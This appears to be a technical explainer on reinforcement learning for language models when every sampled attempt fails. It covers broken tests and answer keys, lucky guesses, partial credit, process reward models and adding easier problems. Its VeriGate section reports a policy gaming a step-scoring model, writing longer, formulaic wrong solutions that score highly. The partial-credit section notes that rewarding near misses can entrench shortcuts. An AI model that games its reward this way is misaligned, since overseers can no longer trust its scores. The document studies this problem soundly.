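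The answer key may be wrong too. If the key for the pencil problem said 99, every correct rollout would fail, and only rollouts that added the 15 would pass. Gupta and Joshi cite annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query problems. A key is suspect when many rollouts agree on a different answer, but they may share a mistake, so someone still has to work the problem.

Software tasks are especially prone to false zeros because the verifier is usually a set of hidden tests written for one particular fix, and other correct fixes can fail them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 benchmark problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems. One set of tests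 imported a function, `get_annotation`, that the task never mentioned, so working solutions without a function of that name failed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after finding about 30% of its tasks broken, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same fault in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks taken from real software projects, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* They gave a model with 9 billion parameters eight attempts at each task. Two stronger language models then searched for tests that might reject a correct fix, and checked by writing such a fix and running the tests on it. Of the tasks that the 9B model never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes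 solved.

Zhang and colleagues gave each never-solved task in a larger pool 16 more attempts with a bigger budget. Of the tasks that stayed unsolved, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those the model now solved at least once. Extra attempts filter out tasks that are hard but solvable, so flawed tasks make up a growing share of those left.

The verdicts rest partly on language models' judgments about which fixes are reasonable, but human annotators' labels in a separate study show a similar gap, 61% against 21%. Repairs also support the verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the task description, the 9B model solved the repaired tasks 2.1 more times out of eight on average, while its results on unchanged tasks showed no difference when measured again. In one repaired task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

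The sampling settings also need checking. *Temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, so 128 rollouts are in effect one rollout repeated 128 times. Low temperatures cause milder repetition. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) spreads a group's rollouts more widely over the possible responses, which reduced the number of groups with identical rewards throughout training.

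### False successes

A single success doesn't settle the matter either, because the model may have guessed. Answers on AIME, the American competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Blind guessing would find the right one within 128 attempts about 12% of the time. On a question with four options, a model that knew nothing would have an s of 25%. (Lucky guesses also complicate comparisons of pass@k, as a later section discusses.)

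Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, tested how well the reasoning in a rollout supports its answer. They took rollouts by two 30-billion-parameter models on DAPO-Math-17K, a widely used set of competition-style problems. They kept the first 90% of each rollout's reasoning, had the model write new endings, and checked the new answers with a verifier that is nearly perfect on this set. For short correct rollouts on hard problems, the new endings were right as little as 74% of the time. For longer correct rollouts, they were right more often.

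A rate of 74% still means that most of these rollouts were close to a solution, and some new endings must have failed because of a mistake in the last tenth. The test is more useful on individual responses. If a problem has one success in 128 attempts and most new endings to that success fail, the model probably guessed. Generating eight endings takes about as much compute as one more full rollout. Keeping 99% of the reasoning makes the test much less informative, because the part kept often already contains the answer.

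Qian and colleagues also found the reverse error, with many wrong rollouts reaching the right answer once the model rewrote the ending. A group in which every rollout fails can therefore contain mostly sound reasoning, and s for such a problem is likely to be well above zero.

In software, false successes are programs that pass the tests but are still wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran further checks on 1,854 different patches that had passed and showed that 26% broke existing behaviour the tests didn't cover. They could not reach a verdict on another 37%. A model may therefore never have solved some of the tasks it appears to solve rarely.

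Collecting more training records will not expose these cases. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the prompts, responses and verdicts from a training run can be identical whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. Someone has to check the accepted answers by other means. Checking a whole dataset is a lot of work, but a problem with one or two successes has only one or two responses to read.

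### How many training problems stay unsolved

Qu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half the problems in DAPO-Math-17K when given 32 attempts at each, of up to 16,000 tokens per attempt. Zhu and Han's smaller 1.7B model failed every attempt on only 7% of its problems, though it had 64 attempts at each. The difference must come largely from the problems, so the failure rate on one dataset is a poor guide to the rate on another. Zhang and colleagues removed the software tasks that their model always solved, and the model failed all eight attempts on 54% of the remaining tasks.

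All of these counts can include false zeros, so the share of problems the model cannot solve is probably smaller. Qu and colleagues used a stricter test to build a set of hard problems, including a problem only if Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. The longer limit removes most of the truncation, and 128 failures put an upper limit of 2.3% on s, but a problem with a wrong answer key would still qualify.

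Even in this set, the model could solve at least some of the problems, though rarely. In a later evaluation, the same untrained model got 0.57% of its attempts right, and its average pass@16 was 7.42%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard problems alone, with no hints, then raised single-attempt accuracy to 13.55%, so training could build on those rare successes.

Continued training alone does not make most such problems solvable. Zhu and Han followed their 147 problems through 1,200 steps of GRPO on the full set of 2,000. Average pass@8 on the 147 rose to about 24% within the first 400 steps and then levelled off. At the end, more than three quarters still had no success in eight attempts, though so few attempts would miss many problems with a small s.

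### Why training recipes discard all-fail groups

An all-fail group gives GRPO no advantages to learn from, so many recipes replace it with a group that has mixed results. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, draws 12 times as many problems as it needs, generates 16 responses to each and scores them. It saves compute by recalculating the probability of every token, a compute-intensive step, only for groups with mixed rewards.

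Discarding problems whose rollouts all succeed or all fail also prevents updates that come mainly from the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) observed such updates when it trained a small model on 190 of these problems, identified using 512 rollouts each.

The cost of writing the responses remains, because nobody knows which groups to drop until the rollouts are finished. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many rollouts it takes on average to get at least one success and one failure:

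1/(s(1 − s)) − 1

This is 3 when s is 50%, 100 when s is 1% and 1,000 when s is 0.1%. According to the paper, published counts of training steps leave out most of this work, because the number of sampling steps is often about five times larger.

Two methods are designed to reduce wasted sampling. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts how likely the model is to solve each problem and, before sampling, skips those that look too easy or too hard. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops at the first correct response. If it finds none, it puts an earlier correct response to the same problem into the group, which doesn't help with problems the model has never solved.

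In plain GRPO, dropping a group in which every attempt failed loses no training signal in that step. But if developers remove the problem from the dataset, the model can't try it again after improving on others. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* makes this criticism of recipes that prune "intractable" problems only at intervals, because their estimates lag behind the model's current ability.

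When Zhang and colleagues trained on the original tasks, 69% of the groups with no successes came from tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes, so discarding those groups would mostly have removed broken tasks. But in a set of tasks that had passed the audit, the model began to solve some it had never solved before. These tasks supplied 6.9% of the groups that carried a learning signal, and filtering by success rate would have removed them.

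In their benchmark results, auditing tasks also worked better than dropping the ones the model never solved. Averaged over two benchmarks, training on the audited tasks improved on the base model by 3.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the original tasks and 0.9 for the original set with every never-solved task replaced. The gap between 1.4 and 0.9 depends on one poor run out of three, so filtering may have done no harm, but it was clearly no substitute for the audit.

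### Choosing a remedy

*When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists the treatments in current use: filtering out all-fail groups, moving the sampling budget, learning from the failures, correcting them with the known answer, and using guidance from outside the model. Which treatment to choose depends on the results of the checks.

| What the checks find | What to do |
|---|---|
| Fresh attempts produce a few successes, and the reasoning in them holds up | Sample more: about 3/s rollouts give a 95% chance of a success |
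| Rollouts hit the token limit, the answer key is wrong, or the verifier rejects correct answers | Repair the checker or raise the limit, then count the successes again |
| Hundreds of complete attempts fail, and the verifier accepts correct solutions, including ones that differ from the reference | Bring in outside information, such as easier related problems, the answer or part of a solution |

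## Changing how the model samples or how it is rewarded

Easier problems, answers and worked solutions take effort to find or write, so a developer can first try making responses more varied or changing what earns a reward, using the existing model and problems. Most of these changes help only on problems the model already solves occasionally. Partial credit can also help on problems the model never solves, but only if some failures are closer to a solution than others.

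### Making responses more random

If a model keeps failing in the same way, more randomness might produce something new. The usual measure of randomness is *entropy*, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. An *entropy bonus* rewards the model for high entropy, regardless of what it writes.

Qu and colleagues tested an entropy bonus on their hard set, the problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually earned some reward on about 6% of these problems. Adding the entropy bonus and a penalty for drifting from the starting model left the share of problems solved in eight attempts about the same. Entropy rose sharply early in training, and the model never recovered.

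We would expect this from the training rule. When every answer in a group fails, every advantage is zero, so only the bonus and the penalty change the policy, and neither depends on whether an answer is right. Randomness also makes long solutions much more likely to fail. If the model picks an acceptable token 99.9% of the time, a 1,000-token solution has a 37% chance of containing no unacceptable tokens. At 99% per token, that chance falls to 0.004%.

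Qu and colleagues also loosened *clipping*, which limits how far GRPO moves a token's probability in one update. With a typical limit, GRPO stops pushing up a token in a successful rollout once it is 1.2 times as likely as it was at sampling. A token with a probability of 1% therefore rises to about 1.2%, so rare but useful moves become more likely only slowly, and a higher limit speeds this up. In the experiment, the model trained with a higher limit solved no more problems than the one trained with the entropy bonus. Entropy rose again, although this time the model was not rewarded for it.

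Their explanation is that a successful rollout on a hard problem contains tokens the model seldom writes. One or two gradient steps make some of these tokens much more likely without making the whole solution likely. The tokens that gain most are often words such as "Wait" or "maybe", which signal a change of course and can be followed by almost anything. The model becomes less sure of its usual tokens without learning to solve the problem reliably, and the effect builds up over many updates. They consider this mechanism likely but do not isolate it in a separate experiment.

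The 6% figure understates how well ordinary training worked, because it comes from eight rollouts per problem of at most 16,000 tokens each. With 16 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens, ordinary training on the hard set raised average pass@16 from 7.42% to 32.89%. Extra randomness therefore failed to improve on a method that was making some progress.

### Optimising pass@k directly

Training for single attempts encourages a model to repeat its most common approach. Training for pass@k requires only one success among k attempts, so it should allow more variety. When Qu and colleagues tried it on the hard set, models trained with larger values of k solved fewer problems and had a lower average success rate on single attempts.

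On problems the model never solves, this objective cannot help. Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, its slope with respect to the model's weights is

k(1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ × (slope of s)

and the slope of s is zero when s is zero, whatever the value of k. The training rule that Qu and colleagues used behaves accordingly. In a group of n rollouts, each correct one gets a reward of k/n. Each wrong one gets k/n times the probability that k − 1 rollouts drawn from the rest of the group include a success. If the whole group failed, that probability is zero and so is every reward.

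The rule can also waste a rare success. In a group of eight rollouts with one correct, each wrong rollout gets (k − 1)/7 of the correct one's reward. This share is three sevenths for k = 4 and the full reward for k = 8. With k = 8, all eight rewards are therefore equal, so GRPO's advantages vanish and the correct rollout provides no learning signal.

Qu and colleagues attribute the slower learning to this shrinking gap. That explanation is less convincing for smaller k, because under the slope formula a problem with small s has almost k times the weight it has in ordinary training. Whether training keeps that extra weight depends on how the recipe rescales rewards within a group.

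### Protecting rare successes

Training can also lose solutions the base model occasionally found, because groups of moderate size mostly reinforce common solutions and miss rare ones. F-GRPO, the method of Plyusov and colleagues, counters this by shrinking the updates from problems the model already solves well. It multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − c/N)^γ

where c is the number of correct rollouts, N is the group size and γ is usually 0.5. In a group of eight, one success leaves 94% of the update in place and seven successes leave 35%. With no successes the factor is 1, but it multiplies advantages that are all zero.

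Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks. CISPO is a variant of GRPO with a different clipping rule, and F-CISPO adds the same factor to it.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO with a lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting | 37.2% | 72.0% |
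| F-GRPO | 38.6% | 70.3% |
| CISPO | 39.5% | 73.2% |
| F-CISPO | 39.5% | 76.8% |

F-GRPO recovered nearly all of the pass@256 that GRPO had lost, and ended level with the base model. A lower learning rate also recovered most of it, so much of F-GRPO's benefit may come from changing the model less. F-CISPO finished above the base model, but plain CISPO did too, by a smaller margin.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied the same loss in formal proofs. They sorted each group's rollouts by probability and found that GRPO almost never made the rarest correct proofs more likely. Nothing in GRPO's formula favours common proofs, so they suspect a bias in the optimiser. This matters because a small relative increase in s improves pass@N mainly for problems with s near 1/N. Multiplying s by 1.2 raises pass@512 from 63% to 70% when s is 1/512, but barely changes it when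 s is 1/8.

One remedy cuts the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter, with the largest cut for the most probable proof in the group. Wrong proofs still get zero reward, and training still skips groups in which every proof failed. Taking two or three gradient steps on each batch also helped. Common proofs reach the clipping limit first, and later steps then act on the rarer ones.

The base model, given 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems, proved 7,707. A model trained with ordinary GRPO proved 7,860 during a single pass through the same list, and one trained with both remedies and a stronger penalty for drifting proved 8,065. Training covered each theorem only once, so any gain on a theorem came from training on others. The best model proved a net 358 more theorems than the base model, equal to 19% of the number the base model had failed to prove.

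The test conditions were favourable, however, because He and colleagues had taken nearly all their theorems from a collection for which an earlier, very compute-intensive search had already found proofs. They reasoned that unsolvable problems provide no useful gradient.

### Learning from failures alone

When every answer in a group is wrong, there is no correct answer to reinforce, but a fixed penalty for wrong answers can still make the model less likely to repeat them. The probability they lose goes to the alternatives, roughly in proportion to what each already had.

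If training eliminated wrong responses that held half of the policy's probability, every remaining response would become twice as likely, so a success probability of 0.1% would rise to 0.2%. To reach 10% this way, training would have to eliminate wrong responses that held 99% of the probability. A real network generalises from one response to others, so it could do better or worse than this, but the failures contain no information about which alternatives are better.

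*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) builds its method, NOPO, around this lack of direction. It considers verifiers that can show an answer is wrong but cannot show it is right. For example, a program that fails one of the example tests published with a programming problem has a bug, but a program that passes them all may still be wrong. NOPO therefore trains only on rejected rollouts, and it pushes less against a rejected response as the response becomes less likely than it was under the base model.

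NOPO learns only from failed samples, but it also multiplies the push by the share of the group that passed the tests. A group in which every sample failed gets zero weight, because it doesn't show where the freed probability should go.

Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with a version that keeps the fading push but gives every group full weight. On Qwen3-8B, average pass@16 over five benchmarks was 52.1% for NOPO, 49.4% for the unweighted version, 48.3% for GRPO and 44.9% for the base model. The weighting also changes how much mixed groups count, so the gap between NOPO and the unweighted version can't be attributed to all-fail groups alone.

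Their most striking result concerns large sampling budgets. With 512 attempts at each of 239 CodeContests programming problems, the smaller Qwen3-4B solved 51.1% before training, 48.5% after GRPO and 67.0% after NOPO. The NOPO model solved 40 problems that the base model never solved and missed only two that it had. Three details of the experiment affect how much this proves:

- **Same problems.** Xu and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, though training used only the published tests. That is a fair way to ask whether training makes a given problem solvable, but it says little about new ones. On benchmarks outside its training, the model also improved (from 22.9% to 32.1% on CodeForces, for example), but those tests allowed only 16 attempts.
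- **Choice of checkpoint.** Long training on failures can make entropy grow out of control. Xu and colleagues therefore evaluated the last saved version from before this happened.
- **Restricted sampling.** At each step the sampler considered only the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability, and at most 20 of them.

The sampling rule could explain some of the 40 newly solved problems. If the base model gives one token a probability of 85%, this sampler picks it every time, even over 512 attempts. If training against failures lowers that probability to 75%, the sampler sometimes picks alternatives. The base model might therefore have solved some of those problems under looser sampling settings. Its score rose only from 50.3% to 51.1% between 256 and 512 attempts, which fits this explanation but would also fit problems that the model couldn't solve under any sampling settings.

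The published tests accept some wrong programs, including about a fifth of the accepted programs that Qwen3-4B wrote for CodeContests before training. A group can therefore count as partly successful without containing a correct program. Even if s is zero on such a problem, NOPO can still move the model towards programs that pass the easy tests, which amounts to a crude form of partial credit.

### Partial credit first, then all or nothing

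*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested partial credit on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game. In these puzzles, robots carrying strips of coloured tape enter a factory. The factory can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and send the robot along different routes depending on the tape's colours. The solver must design a factory that accepts the right robots and rejects the others. The original solutions existed only as images, so the researchers invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles for it.

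They concentrated on a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the factory must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The family has 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of them at pass@128. Over 100 puzzles, that is 12,800 failed attempts, which puts the 95% upper limit on the average success probability at about 0.02%.

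Sun and colleagues trained the model with GRPO in three ways:

- **All or nothing.** A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training went nowhere, since no rollout earned anything.
- **Share of tests passed.** A program that passed seven tests out of ten earned 0.7. The reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.
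- **One after the other.** Training began with the share of tests passed and then switched to all or nothing. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved less than 1% of its attempts. Then the rate climbed steeply, and the finished model solved 100%.

Partial credit gets training started because it gives failed attempts different rewards. Suppose four of eight programs pass half the tests and the other four pass 90%. GRPO gives the better four an advantage of +1 and the worse four −1, exactly as it would if the better four were correct.

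The same property later holds the model back. Suppose now that four programs pass half the tests, three pass 90% and one passes them all:

| Program | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage with all or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Passes half (four programs) | −0.99 | −0.38 |
| Passes 90% (three programs) | +0.87 | −0.38 |
| Passes all (one program) | +1.34 | +2.65 |

With partial credit, the three near misses together get about twice as much positive reinforcement as the one correct program. A model can settle into writing programs that pass most tests but never the last one. All-or-nothing reward gives near misses no credit, but the model can learn from it only if it samples a correct program, which is why it failed from a cold start.

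Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, treat GRPO's upward push on near misses as a flaw because it reinforces answers known to be wrong. Their fix compares each reward with a pass mark whenever the group average is below that mark, so a failed rollout never gets a positive advantage. In their experiments, which trained models to rate other models' solutions, this improved results on subjects outside the training data. On a problem with no successes, though, it would remove the push that helped the Manufactoria model start improving. Training would push the model away from every failure, though less strongly from the better ones. Switching rewards partway through training keeps the push on near misses while it is useful and drops it afterwards.

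The model probably wrote some correct programs during the 450 steps before its success rate rose steeply. Each step used 16 rollouts on each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in all. A success rate of 0.01% would produce one correct program about every 13 steps, and a rate of 0.5% would produce about four per step. Sun and colleagues call the steep rise *grokking*, a word for sudden success after long apparent failure, and describe it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy.

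A steady process could draw the same curve. In the two-response model used earlier for growth rates, GRPO starting from s = 0.01% needs 180 units of time to reach 1%, and only 39 more to get from there to 99%. The curve therefore can't show whether the model found something new after the switch or slowly amplified a solution that the first stage had made just barely possible. Either way, the model ended up solving puzzles it had failed in every earlier attempt. (A later section looks at how far the skill carried over to other tasks.)

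A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 processors, so 450 steps below 1% took well over a day with little visible progress. Sun and colleagues shortened this wait by saving correct programs and adding up to three of them to later groups for the same puzzle. The rise came earlier, but the model then took longer to converge. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue writing also made the rise come earlier, but training became less stable.

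The long wait and steep rise also appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model from another family and in a different set of Manufactoria puzzles. Performance on those puzzles collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered them. A short period of partial credit helped there too, although the model could already solve a few of the puzzles, so the technique is useful when successes are rare as well as when there are none.

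Dense rewards failed on a harder Manufactoria family called PREPEND, where the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program. They also failed on a graph-search task described in the next section.

A graded reward can lead to a solution only if the differences between failures point towards one. On the pencil problem, credit for reaching 84 would favour the rollout that stopped there, one step short of the answer, over the one that added 7 to 12. Credit for tidy formatting would teach only formatting. In the HAS puzzles, a factory that checks for part of the sequence can pass more tests than one that checks for none of it, and extending the same design can solve the puzzle. But if the programs that pass most tests rely on a shortcut, improving them leads away from a real solution.

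### Scoring the steps of a failed solution

A mathematics problem usually has only a final answer to check, so a solution can't earn partial credit for the number of tests it passes. One substitute is a *process reward model*, a separate model trained to score each step of a solution. It can rank wrong solutions by the quality of their reasoning, but its scores are predictions, and the policy may learn to earn high scores without solving the problems.

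In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured this risk by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the MATH problems. When they replaced the verifier's reward with the product of the step scores, the trained model solved 14.2% of a standard set of 500 test problems, compared with 39.8% after ordinary GRPO. On a set of hard problems, the step scores rose during training while correctness stayed flat. Wrong solutions with high scores tended to be longer, with more steps and stock phrases.

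A second process reward model, not used in training, confirmed the problem. It gave the solutions an average score of 0.03, while the model used in training gave them 0.51.

VeriGate limits the damage by using step scores only when every rollout in a group fails. If the group has mixed results, the verifier alone sets the reward. In an all-fail group, each step is credited with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, and the method compares these totals within the group. Adding the same amount to every total, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, therefore has no effect. But if a process reward model scores every step too generously, a step's total is inflated more when more steps follow it, so some incentive to write at length may remain.

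With this rule, accuracy on the 500 test problems was 41.6%, slightly above ordinary GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues also report that the share of problems with no correct rollout fell faster than under GRPO. Before training, all eight rollouts in a group failed on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems in the harder DAPO-Math-17K.

The scores are least reliable on harder problems, where this method depends on them most. On the easier test problems, high scores mostly went to correct solutions. The scores matched correctness much less well on DAPO-Math-17K, where many correct solutions got low scores.

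Agrawal and colleagues also trained only on the hardest cases, 2,969 MATH problems that the model still failed in every rollout after a full pass of ordinary GRPO. The verifier's reward on these problems stayed close to zero under every method they compared, including VeriGate, whose step scores let the model learn from failed attempts. The VeriGate model scored 35.0% on the 500 test problems, against 20.0% for a model trained on the same hard cases with GRPO. GRPO on the full training set had reached 39.8%, so at least part of VeriGate's advantage may come from avoiding the harm of training on problems with almost no reward.

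## Adding easier problems

A developer can also add training problems that the model already solves part of the time. Success on these easier problems may raise the success probability, s, on a harder problem that the model has not yet solved, as in the earlier calculation with two problems that depend on one skill. Experimental results differ on how much this helps.

### Theorems of graded difficulty

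A theorem prover faces a fixed set of statements, so Polu and colleagues gave their prover easier ones. They wrote a program that builds inequalities in Lean by combining well-known ones, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. One setting, from 0 to 6, controls how deeply the program nests the inequalities, and another, from 0 to 7, controls how complicated the expressions inside them are. The program generated 100 statements without proofs for each of the 56 combinations, 5,600 in all. The researchers supplied proofs only for 100 extra statements at depth 1.

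In each round of expert iteration, the prover searched once for a proof of every inequality and of about 25,000 library theorems, then trained on the proofs it found. Nobody sorted the statements by difficulty. A second loop that ran the same searches without retraining the prover proved none of the 800 statements at depth 6, while expert iteration proved six of them.

Six out of 800 is less than 1%, but the prover had seen no proofs at that depth, so it must have learned from other statements. The shallower inequalities may not deserve all the credit, because successful proofs of library theorems also went into the training set. (Zelikman and colleagues saw a similar progression in *STaR*, where a model learned to add longer numbers in stages.)

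The approach also helped on competition mathematics. Polu and colleagues translated 327 exercises into Lean by hand, mostly from textbooks for competition students, again without proofs. The prover eventually proved 100 of them. They also tested it on the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, with 64 attempts at each statement. It proved 33.6% of the statements before expert iteration, 35.2% after expert iteration on the library alone, and 36.6% after expert iteration that included the inequalities and exercises. The gains are small, but the added problems needed only formal statements, which take much less work to write than proofs.

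### Star graphs

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task on which training never produced a success unless it included easier problems. The task uses a *star graph*, which has a central node with several branches. The prompt lists the graph's connections and names the centre and the node at the end of one branch. The model must write the path between them. In their example, which has three branches of length 3, the answer is "4, 2, 7", so the length of a branch includes the centre.

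The hard version has 10 branches of length 10. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it without a mistake would be right one time in ten. The model in the experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, earned no reward during training, so it could not even pick a branch at random and follow it correctly.

#### Why four algorithms failed

Prakash and Buvanesh first tried four training algorithms on the hard graphs alone. The simplest was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. As expected, every advantage under Dr. GRPO was zero.

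The second algorithm, VinePPO, gives each step of a solution its own credit:

credit for a step = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

where V is the share of fresh continuations from that point that reach the right answer. In principle, this can identify a good step inside a failed solution. But if every continuation fails, both values are zero and so is the credit. Sampling more continuations from each point did not produce a success.

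The third, Progress Rewards, uses the same difference but has another model, called the prover, write the continuations. With provers that solved the hard graphs 65% or 85% of the time, about half or more of the steps received non-zero credit. The model being trained still never solved a hard graph, and its responses often broke down into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the policy for their credits to help.

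The last algorithm trains the model to produce at least one success among N attempts. When failure is almost certain, it pushes very hard against wrong answers, which also led to repetitive text. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the text stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

Two of these algorithms therefore failed because they received no signal, and the other two received signals that did not help. All four succeeded on graphs with three branches of length 3, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

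#### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then returned to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data, mixing easier graphs with the hard ones in equal proportions.

| Graphs added to the hard ones | Result on new hard graphs |
|---|---|
| None | No successes |
| 5 branches of length 5 | About 85% correct |
| 2 branches of length 5 | No useful improvement |
| 5 branches of length 2 | No useful improvement |
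| All three kinds | The model learned to solve them |

A model trained only on the 5-by-5 graphs solved about 65% of the hard graphs, so most of the improvement can come from transfer alone. At that success rate, a group of five rollouts contains at least one success 99% of the time, so ordinary training can continue from there.

In the two unsuccessful mixtures, the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. Its written reasoning suggests that it learned methods that work only on the easy problems. When those problems had branches of length 2, the destination was next to the centre, so the model could look up the connection without searching. When they had only two branches, it learned to explore two and then answer.

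The second explanation is incomplete. A model that correctly explored two of the ten branches in a hard graph would find the destination 20% of the time, and training could build on those successes. The actual model probably also made mistakes on the longer branches. But the 5-by-5 graphs also have branches of length 5, and the model trained on them could follow branches of length 10.

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including problems of every available difficulty, since it is hard to know in advance which will help. Their mixture of all three kinds shows that a useful set can still work when problems with shortcuts are added. But the 5-by-5 graphs were already known to be enough on their own, so the result doesn't show that a broad mixture will work when none of its parts does.

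### When easier problems get in the way

Qu and colleagues got the opposite result in mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts, then repeated the training with easier problems mixed in, which the model solved about 30% of the time. With the easier problems, success on the hard problems rose faster at first but levelled off lower than with the hard problems alone. In a separate run, mixing in problems that the model solved about 60% of the time led it to solve even fewer of the hard problems.

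| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% |
| 256 hard | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22% | 23.81% | 57.19% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 25.12% | 61.88% |

The easy problems improved results on AIME but reduced success on the hard set. Increasing their number from 256 to 1,000 sharply cut the model's single-attempt accuracy on the hard set but barely changed the share of hard problems it could solve within 16 attempts (pass@16).

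Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on tasks that already earn reward at the expense of tasks that earn little. In the simple two-response model used earlier, the average push from a problem is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is its success rate. The push from a problem with a 30% success rate is therefore about 37 times as large as the push from one with a 0.57% success rate. The easier problem's push doesn't fall to the harder one's level until the model solves the easier problem 99.4% of the time.

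Training a model heavily on an easy problem can make it worse at a hard one because both depend on the same weights. Suppose each gain in log-odds on the easy problem causes a loss half as large on the hard one. Raising the success rate on the easy problem from 30% to 99% multiplies its odds by 231 and divides the hard problem's odds by about 15. If the success rate s on the hard problem was 0.1%, the average wait for a success grows from 1,000 rollouts to about 15,000. With so few successes on the hard problem, training does little to counteract the decline.

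Qu and colleagues demonstrated the effect with one easy problem and one hard problem. When trained on the hard problem alone, the model earned no reward until it happened to solve it, and then it improved quickly. Adding an easy problem on an unrelated subject slowed learning considerably. Their results for a closely related easy problem are inconsistent. They report in the main text that the model learned slightly faster than on the hard problem alone, but in a figure caption that it needed many more training steps. The related and unrelated problems were about equally easy for the base model, so difficulty alone doesn't explain their different effects. With so few problems, the results could depend on which ones were chosen.

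Fewer rollouts per hard problem could also explain the larger experiment's results. If every run had the same total number of rollouts, each hard problem would have received half as many in the even mixture as in the hard-only run, and about a fifth as many when there were 1,000 easy problems. Fewer rollouts would slow learning, but they are a less natural explanation for the plateau, since the model trained on the hard set alone was still improving.

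### Why the experiments disagree

Perhaps an easier problem helps only if solving it uses the procedure that the hard one needs. The 5-by-5 graphs fit this explanation well. To solve one, as with a 10-by-10 graph, the model has to follow a branch to its end and, if it was the wrong one, go back to the centre and try another. Qu and colleagues chose their easy mathematics problems by success rate, which doesn't ensure that these problems use the same procedures as the hard ones.

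Their two-problem experiment offers some support, because the unrelated problem did more harm than the related one. However, they measured relatedness by comparing numerical representations of the problems' text. Two problems about triangles can be similar by this measure and still need different methods.

The results in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) are harder to reconcile with this explanation. The researchers collected MATH problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, had failed in all 128 attempts. They trained the model on half of these and tested it on the other half. Training on the hard problems alone gave a pass@32 of 9.6%. Adding the ordinary MATH training set improved this considerably, and adding 128 MATH problems chosen at random worked about as well as adding all 6,750. Nobody had matched the added problems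 to the procedures the hard ones required.

The cases also differ in how much the models improved when trained on hard problems alone, and this difference may matter more. Such training achieved nothing on the star graphs, and Sundaram and colleagues' model reached a single-attempt accuracy of only 0.5%. Qu and colleagues' model went from 0.57% to 13.55%. There was therefore little progress for easier problems to disrupt in the first two cases, and a lot in the third.

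Another difference is that Qu and colleagues measured success on the same hard problems they had trained on, while the other two studies used new ones. When Qu and colleagues tested on new problems from AIME, adding easy problems to the training set helped there too. Training on easy problems may therefore improve general ability while making it harder to learn a particular set of hard problems. But AIME is much easier for this model than the hard set, so a better test would leave half of the hard problems out of training and measure success on those.

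None of these explanations fully accounts for the curve Qu and colleagues observed, in which easy problems first sped up progress on the hard set and then held it back. If the easy problems were irrelevant, we wouldn't expect the early gain. The idea of a shared procedure is also hard to test, because outside artificial tasks researchers have no agreed way to tell which procedures two problems share without first training on one of them.

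### Variants of a single hard problem

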